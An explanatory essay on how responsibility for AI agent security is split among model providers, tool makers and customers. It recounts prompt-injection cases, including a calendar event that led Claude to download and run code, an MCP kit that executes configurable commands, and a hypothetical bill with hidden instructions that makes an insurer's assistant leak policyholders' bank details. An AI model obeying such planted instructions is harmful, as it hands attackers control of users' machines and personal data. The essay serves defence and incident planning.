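Anthropic's public policy of May 2026 makes users responsible for what happens when they let Claude Code, its coding agent, edit files without asking. If someone reports a risk and Anthropic responds by warning of it in the documentation instead of fixing it, the company may pay $100 for the report. CoSAI makes model providers accountable for documenting known weaknesses, so this is a small reward for evidence that the software firm would value highly.

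These rules are narrower than the duties in the published divisions. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, but the bounties of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI mostly cover cases where it causes damage in the company's own products. If the software firm finds that a model obeys instructions in white text in bills, the damage occurs in the firm's assistant, so the model provider could treat the report as a complaint about the model's responses.

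The provider may still repair the flaw, because a bounty's scope only determines what the company pays for. Google and Anthropic both invite reports about model behaviour through other channels. But the software firm can't count on a repair by a certain date, so it has to be able to protect the assistant without one.

### The dispute over connectors

In two disputes in 2026, researchers considered the supplier responsible for flaws that the supplier considered the user's responsibility. Both disputes involved Anthropic and the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

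#### A calendar entry that runs code

In February, the browser security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. The extensions are MCP servers that people install on their computers with one click. Unlike browser extensions, they run with the user's full privileges and without a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.

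LayerX tested Claude with one extension that reads Google Calendar and another that can run commands. The researchers created a calendar event called "Task Management", with instructions to download code from a web address and run it, then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude read the event and ran the code. An attacker who can put an event in someone's calendar could therefore take over that person's computer. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

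Anthropic declined to repair the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", because users choose which servers to install and what to permit. A spokesperson added that a victim would need to have allowed the tools to run without prompts, and advised people to be as careful with MCP servers as with any other software.

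The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whose job it was to prevent it. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't dispute the facts.

Anthropic makes a good point about prompts. If Claude normally asks before running a command, the supplier chose the safer default and the user removed it. LayerX's description of the attack as "zero-click" also understates the user's role, since the user had to install two extensions, switch off the prompts and make a vague request.

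But a user who approves each extension separately may not think about what the extensions can do together. Ten extensions make 45 pairs, and 50 make 1,225. LayerX argues that calendar data should not reach a tool that runs code until the user has explicitly agreed at least once. Anthropic could build this check for all users, who would otherwise each have to identify the dangerous pairs themselves. By the least-cost argument, the supplier should warn about the combination, and the user should be responsible for ignoring the warning.

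#### A command in the developer's kit

In April, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described a problem in Anthropic's official MCP kits, which programmers use to build connectors. One way to start a connector is to give the kit a command, which it runs on the local machine. If an application lets outsiders edit the settings that contain this command, outsiders can run any command on that machine.

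OX ran commands on six live platforms this way and listed flaws in ten products. It asked Anthropic to change the kits, for example by allowing only approved commands. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX, Anthropic considers the design a secure default and expects developers to check the input that reaches it.

Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that ARMO, another security company, defends that view. This part of the kit is meant to run commands, and ARMO considers it no more dangerous than other tools that programmers use to download and install code. Patch Day Alert also treats OX's figure of 150 million downloads as an estimate, because automated systems download the same package many times.

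OX's own list gives some support to each side. OX marked only three of the ten products as patched, which suggests that leaving the repair to every developer is slow. But one of the ten already had a list of approved commands, and OX got around it. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* argues that Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, also filtered commands and failed, so developers may not be able to do the job that Anthropic leaves to them. Flowise's failure also suggests that a filter in Anthropic's kit might not have fully fixed the problem.

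Anthropic, which wrote MCP, donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer who wants to change the standard now has to persuade both that body and Anthropic.

The software firm should write the command itself and never let a policyholder's input or the model's output change it. The firm can do this today, whoever wins the argument about the kit.

#### The call for a shared responsibility model

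LayerX's Roy Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that the calendar case showed the need for a shared responsibility model for AI. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* makes the same argument. Its author's company had reported flaws in several AI tools, and the vendors "almost universally" replied that the problem wasn't theirs. They accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection, browser flaws and user error as out of scope.

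The article proposes a division of responsibility like the one used in cloud computing. For platforms with plugins and connectors, vendors would enforce sandboxes, permissions and safe interfaces, and customers would vet the extensions. This would make Anthropic responsible for the missing sandbox in LayerX's case. That seems right, though some extensions are useful because they can reach the whole computer.

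By 2026, however, several shared responsibility models already existed, and Anthropic is one of CoSAI's partner organisations. The researchers lacked a supplier that had agreed to repair this kind of flaw. Another model would help them only if suppliers rewrote their bounty rules and contracts to match it.

### An incident that crosses all five parties

Suppose the orchestration provider releases an update on a Friday. By mistake, the new version drops the policyholder's identity from the assistant's follow-up searches, and the software firm installs it without repeating its tests. On Saturday, a fraudster with a genuine policy uploads a bill containing hidden instructions to retrieve other people's claims. The cloud host's filter flags the instructions but lets them through because the firm has set it only to record. The model follows the instructions, the insurer's claims database accepts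 a search without an identity, and the assistant prints the names and bank details of 200 policyholders.

The cloud host's filter worked as the software firm had configured it, but each of the other four parties could have prevented the leak or made it less likely. The insurer first needs to find out that the leak happened.

#### Detection

The first sign of the leak is the filter's alert on Saturday. The host sends it to the software firm's account, which nobody checks until Monday. An engineer then sees one message among many, which looks as if it was blocked, and moves on. The insurer learns of the leak on Wednesday, when a policyholder complains that a caller knew her account number.

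The response stalls here if nobody is responsible for reading alerts at weekends. The software firm is the natural choice for this job, because it controls the filter and receives the alerts. It also needs a telephone number at the insurer and permission to call before it is certain there is a problem.

#### Logs

No single company can reconstruct the whole event:

| Party | What it may hold |
|---|---|
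| Insurer | Database searches, payments and complaints |
| Software firm | The fraudster's messages, and the full prompts and replies if it chose to keep them |
| Orchestration provider | The history of the update, and tool calls if it runs the software itself |
| Cloud host | Requests to the model, the filter's alerts and changes to settings |
| Model provider | Known weaknesses of this version, and perhaps retained prompts |

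CoSAI says an agent's log should include the agent's identity, the session, each tool call with its values, and any attempts to cross a boundary. It makes the insurer responsible for deciding how long to keep session logs and the cloud host responsible for providing the settings. If the insurer decides on a year but doesn't tell the software firm, the firm may delete the logs after 30 days.

Even complete logs are hard to combine if each company numbers its records differently. The software firm could attach one reference number to each claim and include it in every search and model request. An investigator could then find the same conversation in several companies' records in minutes.

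#### Switching the assistant off

Several parties can step in, and each can stop something different. The insurer can cancel the payment key, but the assistant would still print bank details. If the insurer also cuts off the assistant's access to the claims database, the leak stops at once. The software firm can take the whole assistant offline. The cloud host or the model provider could suspend the firm's account, which might also shut down products the firm sells to other insurers.

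A delay in shutting down the assistant is more likely to come from doubt about who may do it than from the lack of a shutdown control. A shutdown leaves policyholders with no quick way to claim, and the software firm may owe the insurer money for the downtime, so an engineer who isn't sure might wait for a manager. The contract should therefore let a named person on duty at either company shut down the assistant without anyone else's approval, and neither company should owe the other anything for a false alarm.

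#### Telling the people affected

The insurer decides why and how the assistant uses policyholders' data. Under the GDPR, it must therefore report the leak to the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of learning of it. If the risk to policyholders is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. The software firm must inform the insurer, and the firm's suppliers must inform the firm.

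These reports pass from one company to the next. If the orchestration provider discovers the fault first and takes two days to tell the software firm, and the firm takes two more, the insurer hears after four days. The insurer's 72-hour period may only start then, but the fraudster has had the bank details all along. A limit of 12 hours for each company would cut the delay to one day. A large supplier may not agree to that limit, in which case the firm should at least watch the supplier's public notices.

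Notifying policyholders also requires facts from several companies. Only the insurer knows the policyholders' addresses, and the software firm's logs show whose details the assistant printed. If those logs are missing, the insurer may have to warn every policyholder in the database.

#### Repair

The orchestration provider corrects its update, the software firm sets the filter to block, and the insurer configures its database to reject searches without an identity. The insurer's change is probably the most important, because it would have stopped this leak even with the other faults. The model provider may eventually train a more resistant model, but the assistant can safely return to service before then if the other repairs work.

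The software firm should check that the repairs work by uploading the same bill to a copy of the assistant that holds invented claims, first with all the repairs in place and then with each one switched off in turn. If the firm tests only with every repair in place, the test might pass just because the filter recognised Saturday's text, even though the database was still open.

CoSAI's plan for adopting its framework includes rehearsals of this kind in the fourth month, with a separate test of coordination between vendors. The insurer and the software firm could start with a smaller rehearsal, calling every emergency number in the contract on a Saturday afternoon.
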